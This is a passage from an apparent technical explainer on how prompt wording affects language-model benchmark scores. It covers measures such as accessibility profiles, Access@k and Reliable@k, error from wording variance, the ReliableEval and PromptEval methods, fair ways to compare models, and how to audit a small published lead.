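They recommend the combined score for choosing a model to run a platform with many different tasks, which requires both a high maximum and steady results. But the combined score can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model scores 70% under 99 wordings and 90% under one. Its combined score is 0.722. If the best wording rises to 95% and nothing else changes, the combined score drops to 0.715, because the wider gap between maximum and average lowers the score more than the higher maximum raises it. Reporting the maximum and the average separately avoids this and takes little extra space.

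The choice of measure made a large difference to the old models' scores in these experiments. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest maximum accuracy, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across wordings. A developer who searched for a good template could have used either model, but someone who typed the request in their own words would usually have got a wrong answer. On most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction were not the top three by maximum or average.

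In the same experiments, Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the models before and after removing the invalid paraphrases, which were 10 to 16% of the total. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with an average Kendall's tau between 0.95 and 0.99, once they left out a task that probably had a faulty scoring script. An evaluator with hundreds of machine-written instructions may therefore be able to rank models without reading every instruction. However, bad instructions can still lower every model's average accuracy.

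### Accessibility profiles

All three measures are calculated from the accuracy under each wording, so they don't show whether a model gets the same items right each time. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a measure for each item. An item's *accessibility* is the share of its equivalent wordings under which the model succeeds, which is the pᵢ of the earlier variance split. The values for all the items in a benchmark make up the model's *accessibility profile*.

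An item is *reliable* if the model gets it right under every wording tested, *absent* if under none, and *brittle* if the result depends on the wording. The *latent share* is the proportion of items that the model gets right under at least one wording. Two further measures describe what happens when someone makes k attempts, each in a different wording:

Access@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Reliable@k = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

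Access@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over the N items. When k is 1, both equal the average accessibility. Access@k matters when failures are easy to notice and retry, as when a test suite checks a program. Reliable@k matters when nobody checks the answer or another program acts on it.

The formulas assume that pᵢ is known exactly. With only m wordings, of which the model gets cᵢ right, the unbiased estimate of Reliable@k for an item is the share of all possible sets of k wordings in which every answer is right:

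C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

For Access@k, the estimate is 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The earlier table of four items and four wordings shows how this works for k = 2. Four wordings make six pairs.

| | Right under | Pairs with both right | Pairs with at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Item 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
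| Item 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Item 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Average | 0.5 | Reliable@2 = 0.375 | Access@2 = 0.625 |

Squaring the four values of pᵢ and averaging them would give 0.406 for Reliable@2, which is too high because it allows the same wording to count as both attempts. For k = 2, the two results in the last row always add up to twice the average accessibility, which here is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

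Models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how much their results depend on wording. Suppose one model gets the same half of the items right under every wording, and another gets every item right under half the wordings and none right under the rest. Both average 50%. With five attempts, the first has an Access@5 and a Reliable@5 of 50%, while the second has an Access@5 of 97% and a Reliable@5 of 3%.

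### What the profiles show

Faghih and colleagues measured profiles on six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each, plus versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. Most of the models are small or old, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4.1 mini reworded the questions, and two other models and an entailment test checked that the meaning was preserved. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97 to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Each item had at least five valid wordings, including the original, and typically seven to ten. The table gives the median over the models, taken separately for each column.

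| | Items | Right in the original wording | Right under every wording | Right under at least one | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 618 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 471 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 902 | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 | 106 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU | 634 | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 600 | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

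The "every wording" column has the same weakness as Parupudi's count over 26 configurations: it can never rise as the evaluator adds wordings. Reliable@5 measures reliability over five attempts whether the evaluator tested seven wordings or seventy, so results from different studies are easier to compare. It averages over every possible group of five wordings, whereas reliable@k in IFEval++ uses one fixed group of k prompts.

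On five of the benchmarks (all but SimpleQA), 118 pairs of models had average accessibilities within 2 points of each other. In 62 of these pairs (53%), one model had the higher Access@5 and the other the higher Reliable@5. Such reversals between nearly tied models are largely a result of arithmetic. If two models have exactly the same average, their Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to the same total, so a model that leads on one must trail by the same amount on the other. Much the same holds for larger k whenever one model's successes are more concentrated than the other's. The size of the reversals is therefore more informative than their frequency.

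Most of the reversals were small. In 11 of the 118 pairs, both gaps were larger than 2 points, and in eight of those both were statistically significant. The largest reversal was on MMLU, between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost identical averages. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. On BFCL, GPT-5.4 mini led Qwen3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 and trailed it by 6.8 points on Access@5. A company choosing between those two models needs to know whether its software can detect a failed call and try again.

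A model update can also change reliability in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3 lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.0 points on average and the share of items answered correctly under every wording by 10.9 points. With Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while that share fell by 4.4. On GSM8K, reasoning raised the share by more than it raised accuracy for all six sizes, so reasoning does not always make models less consistent.

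The profiles give some evidence that original wordings slightly inflate accuracy on most benchmarks. In Faghih and colleagues' comparisons of smaller and larger models, accuracy on the original wording was about 1 to 2 points above the average accessibility, measured with machine-written paraphrases, on TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 and BFCL. It was about half a point below on MMLU. Faghih and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the inflation isn't systematic, because the original result disagrees with the majority of wordings in both directions on every benchmark.

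### Rewording compared with resampling

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some items may be brittle for reasons other than wording. Romanou and colleagues could not separate the effect of wording from this variation, but Faghih and colleagues tested both in one experiment. Four models answered about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, with seven wordings of each question and five samples of each wording. The temperature was 0.7, which makes the choice of each token partly random.

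In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, they differed 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness could vary little.

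Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Tests that sample one prompt repeatedly therefore overstate how dependable a model will be for people who phrase their requests differently. They also understate what it can do for someone who rewords a request after a failure.

Resampling still accounts for some of the brittleness. In the main experiment, the models always took the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with the same setting, 1.2 to 2.3% of the individual results changed, which changed the estimated accessibility of 5.5 to 11.6% of the items.

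### How many wordings an average needs

An average over wordings varies with the items and with the wordings that the evaluator happened to choose. In simplified form, its standard error is

error = √( item variance / n + wording variance / m )

where n is the number of items and m the number of wordings. Suppose a model gets about 80% of 1,000 items right. The item variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose also that its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points from one wording to another, which makes the wording variance 0.03² = 0.0009. One wording gives an error of √(0.00016 + 0.0009) = 0.033, or 3.3 points. Ten wordings give √(0.00016 + 0.00009) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

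Adding items does not remove the second term. With 10,000 items and one wording, the error is still 3.0 points. The usual confidence interval leaves this term out, so it becomes more misleading as the test grows. In the example, the usual 95% interval would contain the model's true average over wordings 55% of the time with 1,000 items and 20% of the time with 10,000.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in Chatbot Arena data, with LLM judges in place of human voters. Intervals calculated from one judge with one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. Both the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt contributed to the undercoverage.

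The wording term applies in full when one task instruction covers every item. If the evaluator rewords each question separately, the term shrinks as the number of items grows.

In the invented example of models A and B, A's five accuracies have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so its average of 78% has a standard error of 7.1/√5 = 3.2 points from the choice of wordings alone. B's average is 2 points higher, a difference smaller than that error. The five wordings show that A is unstable, but they are too few to establish which model has the higher average.

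### Spreading wordings over the items

The simplified formula contains the number of items and the number of wordings, but not the number of answers the model has to write. This suggests a cheap design in which each item appears under only one of the ten wordings, chosen at random. The full formula that Messing uses shows what this gives up. It includes a term for the way particular wordings help on some items and hurt on others, and another for variation between runs. Leaving out the second for simplicity, the error becomes

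error = √( item variance / n + wording variance / m + interaction variance / number of answers )

Suppose that a quarter of the 0.16 in the example, 0.04, comes from such interactions and the other 0.12 from stable differences between items.

| Design | Answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one wording | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 items, one wording | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 items, each under one of ten wordings | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
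| 500 items, each under two of ten wordings | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 items, each under all ten wordings | 10,000 | 1.5 points |

Giving each item one of ten wordings takes no more model calls than an ordinary run and halves the error. Running every item under all ten wordings takes ten times as many calls and reduces the error by another tenth of a point. Mizrahi and colleagues used the first design to estimate averages for OpenAI's models, drawing a random paraphrase for each item and repeating this 20 times.

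This design can't measure Reliable@k, because it never tests an item twice. To measure it, Faghih and colleagues suggest testing half the items with two wordings each, which also takes the same number of model calls as one ordinary run. They simulated this 2,000 times for each model. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 items, the estimates of average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were within 5 points of their full values in at least 95% of the simulations for every model. On TruthfulQA, with 471 items, Reliable@2 met that standard for only about half the models. A tolerance of 5 points is also too loose to separate models with similar scores, which requires more items or more model calls.

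### ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a recipe for choosing the number of wordings:

1. Set a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. They suggest 1 percentage point and 10%.
2. Define the changes that preserve meaning, such as new instructions, a different order of options, or numbers in place of letters.
3. Run one inexpensive reference model on a large number of random variants, for example 100. Then draw many smaller subsets of those results, and find the smallest size at which nearly all the subset averages fall within the margin of the average over all 100.
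4. Run every model on that many variants, and report the median and the spread as well as the mean.

The third step saves money because only the reference model has to answer all 100 variants. Lior and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reference, which cost $420 across three benchmarks. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost $60 to $100 each. Llama 3.1 8B would have been a cheaper reference. It needed at least as many variants as the 70B model to reach the same precision, so the number it needed was a safe upper limit.

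To keep the average score within ε points of its true value 95% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly (1.96 × σ / ε)² wordings, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across wordings. A margin of 1 point requires about 4 wordings if σ is 1 point, 35 if it is 3, and 194 if it is 7.1.

These values of σ are realistic. The five models' standard deviations ranged from about 1.7 to 7.1 points on GPQA Diamond and from less than 1 to 5.6 on MMLU. The variants changed the order and labels of the answer options as well as the wording, so wording alone would probably produce less variation. On SimpleQA, four of the five standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. Each variant also used a new random sample of 1,000 questions, which by itself would produce about that much variation, so those four results are hardly evidence of sensitivity to prompts.

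The recipe can also give too few variants. Each subset is drawn from the same 100 results as the average it is compared with, so the difference between the two averages shrinks to zero as the subset grows to 100. The recipe gives about 26 variants instead of 35 if σ is 3 points, and about 66 instead of 194 if σ is 7.1. The evaluator can avoid this by taking σ from the reference run and using the formula above.

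Testing every item in even ten wordings multiplies the work. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, followed Lior and colleagues' approach and used up to ten versions of each of its 222 questions. This produced 2,131 prompts for each model and 36,227 answers in all, each scored by two LLM judges.

### PromptEval

An average is not always enough. A company whose customers have no practice in writing prompts may want to know how the model does under the worst wordings, and this requires an accuracy for each template. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate these accuracies from a small fraction of the answers. Their method, *PromptEval*, works as follows:

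1. Draw pairs of templates and items at random, keeping the number of pairs roughly equal for every template and for every item.
2. Run the model on those pairs only, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Estimate a value θ for each template, which is higher if the template helps, and a value β for each item, which is higher if the item is hard.
4. Predict the result for every pair that was not run.
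5. Average the real and predicted results for each template, and sort the templates by their accuracy.

The prediction in step 4 comes from a formula that designers of school tests have long used:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A template with θ = 1.0 and an item with β = −0.4 give a probability of 0.80. With a worse template (θ = 0.2), the probability for the same item is 0.65.

PromptEval needs a model of templates and items because each template gets so few answers. With 100 templates and 200 answers, each template has only two, so their average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval also uses results from the other templates to estimate how difficult those two items are. More elaborate versions use the text of the templates, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones, and these versions were usually more accurate.

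On MMLU, 200 answers per subject were enough to estimate the median accuracy well. That is 0.88% of all the combinations of template and question, slightly fewer answers than a single template requires. The extremes needed more answers. Maia Polo and colleagues found that accurate estimates across the whole range take as many answers as two to four single-template runs, instead of 100.

They suggest reporting quantiles of the accuracies. The 50% quantile is the typical result, the 95% quantile is what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile represents a user without that skill. The 5% quantile is steadier than the worst accuracy, which depends heavily on how many odd templates the pool contains. But the 5% quantile describes inexperienced users only if the pool contains the kinds of prompt they write. Most of the variation among the MMLU templates was in formatting,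 such as colons and line breaks, which ordinary users seldom think about.

The formula also assumes that a good template helps on every item. It has no term for wording that helps on some items and hurts on others, which is what makes an item brittle in Faghih and colleagues' sense. PromptEval can therefore estimate how much a benchmark score depends on the template, but it can't replace an accessibility profile.

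Maia Polo and colleagues collected the full results for 15 open models on MMLU to check their method. Averaged over all 57 subjects, scores changed fairly little between templates, and Llama 3 70B came first under every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was around 10 points for most models. An evaluator who publishes scores for separate subjects therefore needs more wordings than one who publishes only the overall average.

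### Starting with a pilot

The number of wordings worth trying depends on how much the wording affects the score, which varies widely between tests. A small pilot can measure this effect. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* describes the process in two stages, using terms from *generalizability theory*, a branch of the statistics of testing. A *G-study* estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, and a *D-study* uses those estimates to project the error for other numbers of prompts, models and runs.

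Messing applied this approach to 200 MMLU questions with four wordings and three models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and all effects involving the wording for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings. For a test like this, the budget should go to more questions first. Once all 200 were in use, an evaluator could not reduce the error further with a single wording, but adding wordings roughly halved it. Repeating each prompt three times was the worst use of the budget, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design the pilot recommended.

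A pilot with very few wordings gives only a rough estimate. If five wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6. Part of the 3 points may come from the small number of items. With 100 items and the interaction variance in the earlier example, the accuracies would vary by about 2 points even if no wording were better than another overall.

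The evaluator also has to check the scoring before trusting the pilot. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, because the harness cut off many of the replies before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. The pilot results would then have suggested using dozens of wordings to average away a fault in the harness.

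## Comparing models fairly and judging a published figure

An evaluator who compares models has to decide which wordings each model gets. Three policies are common, and they can give opposite results from the same data. The table applies them to the invented models A and B. Across five wordings, A's accuracy ranged from 69% to 88% and B's from 79% to 81%.

| Policy | Question it answers | Result for A and B | How it can favour a model |
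|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for all | Which model does best with this exact request? | A by 7 points with wording 1, B by 11 with wording 5 | The wording may suit one model's training |
| Best wording for each | Which model is best once a developer has tuned the prompt? | A by 7 | One model may get a longer or better search |
| Same random sample of wordings for all | Which model is best for people who write their own requests? | B by 2 | The sample may resemble what one model trained on |

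Giving every model the same wording can make a comparison unfair. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a good prompt for one model is often a poor one for another, even within a model family. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, give an example from HELM, a widely used evaluation suite. HELM's usual prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini scored 34.0% with that prompt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude scored 35.3%. o3 Mini reasons before it answers even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so leaving out the request barely changed its score but lowered Claude's by 14 points.

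Under the best-wording policy, a model's score depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. Suppose two models have the same mean accuracy across wordings, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five wordings will on average be 3.5 points above that mean, and the best of 50 will be 6.7 points above it. A developer who tries 50 wordings on its own model and five on a rival's can therefore expect a lead of about 3 points, even though the models are equally good. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the search budget as part of what the evaluator measures, so a fair comparison gives every model the same budget and states it.

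A random sample of wordings removes the search, but someone still has to write them. If one company's model writes them all, they may be closer to what that company's other models were trained on. Random sampling also counts failures on wordings that a developer with a fixed template would never use.

### Rankings after tuning

Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods, and compared the HELM ranking with the ranking under each model's best method. The order changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason, which raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%. Programs that searched for better instructions and worked examples reached only 66.3%. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of leaving out a request for reasoning than about the effect of phrasing.

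Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that companies should tune the prompt for each model before choosing one, because they will tune it anyway before using the model. They tested five models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five internal business tasks, using GPT-4o to suggest improvements to the instructions. The rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, which means nearly four of the ten pairs of models switched order. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

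The argument is sound for a company that will tune its prompts, but the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, and repeating it might have produced yet another ranking. Tuning also made some models worse on some tasks. Some of the gain came from fixing the form of the answers, as when one model stopped returning empty values in a data-extraction task.

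*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found much smaller effects. It tested 15 models with three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The top and bottom groups stayed the same under all three prompts. Models in the middle of the ranking scored so closely that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 moved them several places.

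### How far a developer's choice can move a leaderboard

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, the main leaderboard for them, uses one instruction per task and lets developers supply their own.

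Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open models on 11 English datasets for search, classification, clustering and judging similarity. Three language models wrote instructions for each dataset, and about 40 remained after near-duplicates were removed. The researchers then ranked the models under two kinds of selective choice, using *Borda count*, which gives a model one point for every rival it beats on a dataset.

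In the milder case, one developer uses the best instruction for its own model on each dataset, while the other models keep their defaults. In the main text, bge-large rose from fifth to third. In an appendix that resamples the datasets and instructions 1,000 times, its average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90. Two smaller models from the same family gained about one place each, and the three leading models kept their ranks.

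In the extreme case, one model gets its best instructions and all the others get their worst. Each of the six models then came first or very close to it, including the one that had been last. A developer can't do this on a public leaderboard, where it controls only its own instructions, but a company that publishes its own comparison table controls the instructions for every model in it. The appendix attributes most of the instability to the rivals' instructions, so a reader of such a table should first ask how the company chose the instructions for the models it beat.

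The default instructions were not neutral either. The three BGE models used "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages" on all 11 datasets, although only three involve search. On several other tasks, their published scores were far below those from most of the new instructions. Most models' published scores were above their median, though, as expected if developers report the prompt that worked best in development. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this can happen without intent to mislead.

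The researchers also state the study's limits. The models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, the instructions are machine-written, and larger or commercial models may react differently. They also found the best instructions using the same data they used for the ranking, so part of each gain is luck.

### Whether the best wording stays the best

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much such a choice depends on luck. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, and tested them with three small, older models on five random samples of items. The table shows the results for samples of 200 items.

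| | Average rank correlation between samples | Pairs of samples with the same best prompt | Different "best" prompts in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.60 | 0% | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 10% | 4 |

The good and bad prompts were fairly consistent across the samples, but the best prompt was seldom the same. Du and colleagues describe MMLU as the steadier benchmark, but in their results it was steadier only for Qwen.

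This matters little to someone who just wants a good prompt, because the prompts that swap places at the top of the ranking have similar accuracy. It matters much more for a published score. Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound (its mean score minus a penalty for variation) instead of the highest mean. On samples not used to choose the prompt, this gave higher accuracy in six of 18 comparisons, lower in four and the same in eight, so the case for it is weak. The GSM8K results also need some caution, because the chosen prompts averaged only 23 to 37%, while Aali and colleagues measured at least 80% for Qwen3 4B, a newer model that is also small. Accuracy may have differed between prompts partly because the scoring rule could not extract the answer from some responses.

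### Choosing on some items and scoring on others

Choosing the best of several wordings inflates its score, just as choosing the best of several model versions does, because chance probably raised the winner's score on the items used for the comparison. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to report its performance.

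*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated the size of this effect for programs that rewrite prompts automatically. The researchers simulated searches in which no rewrite was truly better than the original. In a typical run, the best of nine candidates on 100 items appeared to gain 2.6 points, and the best of 20 on 50 items 6.2 points. In one real search, a rewrite raised the score from 0.620 to 0.776 on the items used to choose it but lowered it by 3.2 points on new items.

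The remedy is to split the items at random before trying any wording. An evaluator with 1,000 items might use 300 to choose a wording for each model and the other 700 for the final score. Scoring on 700 items instead of 1,000 widens the margin of error by about 20%. Aali and colleagues tuned their prompts on separate items, but then used the test scores to pick the best of the five methods, which reintroduced a little of the bias. An evaluator who averages over a random sample of wordings doesn't have to choose one, so all 1,000 items can go toward the final score.

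Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose repeating the split many times when items are scarce. Their method fixes a shortlist of wordings, weights them by their scores on one part of the items, measures the weighted result on the other part, and averages over the splits. In their main experiments, the weights hardly favour the better wordings. Two wordings with accuracies of 80% and 70% would get 52% and 48% of the weight. The result is therefore close to the average over the shortlist. An evaluator who wants the accuracy of the single best wording would need a rule that gives better wordings much more weight.

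Ranking models inflates the top score just as ranking wordings does, because the top model was probably lucky too. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this luck by repeatedly drawing random tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries, two entries shared first place at 79.2%. Luck inflated the top score by an estimated 0.9 points, and the plausible ranks of 13 entries overlapped at the top. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. These estimates cover only luck from the choice of tasks, so wording adds further uncertainty.

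### Rewording to steady pairwise rankings

Some rankings come from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no ranking can fit. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, used rewording to reduce these cycles. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and an LLM judge compared 20 models' answers to all 400 versions, including the originals. The researchers then ranked the models using the 25 of 50 versions in each of eight categories that produced the fewest cycles.

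With GPT-5 as the judge, the average correlation with the public Arena ranking was 0.85 for the original questions, 0.86 for all versions and 0.89 for the filtered ones. With a weaker open judge, the figures were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.86. Rewording alone therefore raised the correlation only slightly.

Filtering helped more, but with GPT-5 as the judge, much of the gain seems to have come from dropping whole questions, which changes what the test covers, rather than from finding better wordings. When Huang and colleagues kept at most two versions of each question, so that no question could dominate, the correlation under GPT-5 fell back to 0.86. They also warn that consistent verdicts aren't necessarily valid. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will never produce a cycle.

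### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the studies on training for the test task, has made the best-known case for trusting rankings more than scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He summarises the argument of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In image recognition, models' accuracies changed even between similar datasets, but their order stayed nearly the same, even on a dataset that researchers had designed to be as different as possible from the original. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main thing those benchmarks produced.

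He doesn't extend this to today's language models. They differ in how much they were trained on the test task, and their benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models can change the order of the models already in a combined ranking. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. On a Borda count, which gives a model one point for each model it beats on each task, A leads by 2 points to 1. Two new models then lose to both on the first two tasks, but finish between B and A on the third. A now has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging accuracies avoids this problem.

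The experiments with reworded questions partly support Hardt's view. Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording lowered accuracy by about 5 points but hardly changed the order of 34 models, though the models' scores were far apart to begin with. A published ranking is therefore reasonable evidence for comparing models whose scores differ widely, but poor evidence for those ranked next to each other. A buyer who needs at least 80% accuracy can't tell from a ranking whether a model reaches it, and should measure accuracy on their own requests.

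### What a report should disclose

A reader needs six things to judge a published figure:

- **Templates:** the full text that each model received, including any system prompt and worked examples.
- **How the evaluator chose them:** how many wordings it tried for each model, and on which items.
- **Scoring rule:** the parser or the judge with its instruction, and the share of replies it could not read.
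- **Type shares:** how many items belong to each instruction type, with accuracy for each.
- **Number of wordings** behind the score.
- **Spread:** the standard deviation across wordings, for each model and for the difference between models.

A comparison of two models depends on how much the difference between their scores varies across instruction wordings. The variation in each model's own score doesn't determine this, because a poor wording can lower both scores equally and leave the difference unchanged.

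Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looked at the results that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published with new models in one week of September. Taken at face value, the results put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at agentic coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts that order, and complains that developers usually publish such results with very little detail about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether two scores in the same table come from comparable tests.

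MTEB does better on the first item, since anyone can look up its default instructions. But its rules don't stop a developer from trying many instructions and submitting the best result, and each score comes from one instruction, with no spread reported. Developers could easily report most of the missing information, because they already have the templates and know how many they tried, but measuring the spread would require new model runs.

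### Auditing a 1.5-point lead

Suppose a developer announces that its model X beats model Y by 81.5% to 80.0% on 1,000 items. The developer reports using one template for both models but doesn't explain how it chose that template.

The first step is to calculate the standard error of the difference from the item-by-item results. Only X was right on 80 items, only Y was right on 65, and both were right or both were wrong on the other 855. The standard error is therefore √(80 + 65 − 15²/1,000) / 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points.

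The single template gives no information about wording, so the auditor runs a pilot with other templates. It suggests that the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 2 points from one wording to another. The two errors combine as before:

- One wording: √(1.2² + 2²) = 2.3 points, a 95% margin of about 4.6 points
- Ten wordings: √(1.2² + 2²/10) = 1.4 points, a 95% margin of about 2.7 points

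The lead is not established in either case. The developer's own error bar would probably have included only the 1.2 points, but even that gives a margin of 2.4 points, which exceeds the 1.5-point lead before any variation from wording is counted. Adding more wordings alone would not establish the lead. If the lead stayed the same, about 3,000 items and 40 wordings would reduce the margin to 1.5 points.

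How the developer chose the template could matter more than any of this. If the developer tried five templates and published the one with the largest lead, two equally good models would show an average gap of about 2.3 points from the choice of wording alone. The auditor should ask how many templates the developer tried, and then check the scoring. If the parser failed on 3% of Y's replies and 1% of X's, and most of the answers it failed to read were correct, the lead would disappear. Reweighting the items to match the buyer's own mix of instruction types could also reverse the lead.

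X is still slightly more likely to be the better model, provided that the developer did not choose the template because of the result it gave. A buyer who has to choose today can reasonably take X if both cost the same, but this lead is not a good reason to pay more for X or to replace a working system built on Y.
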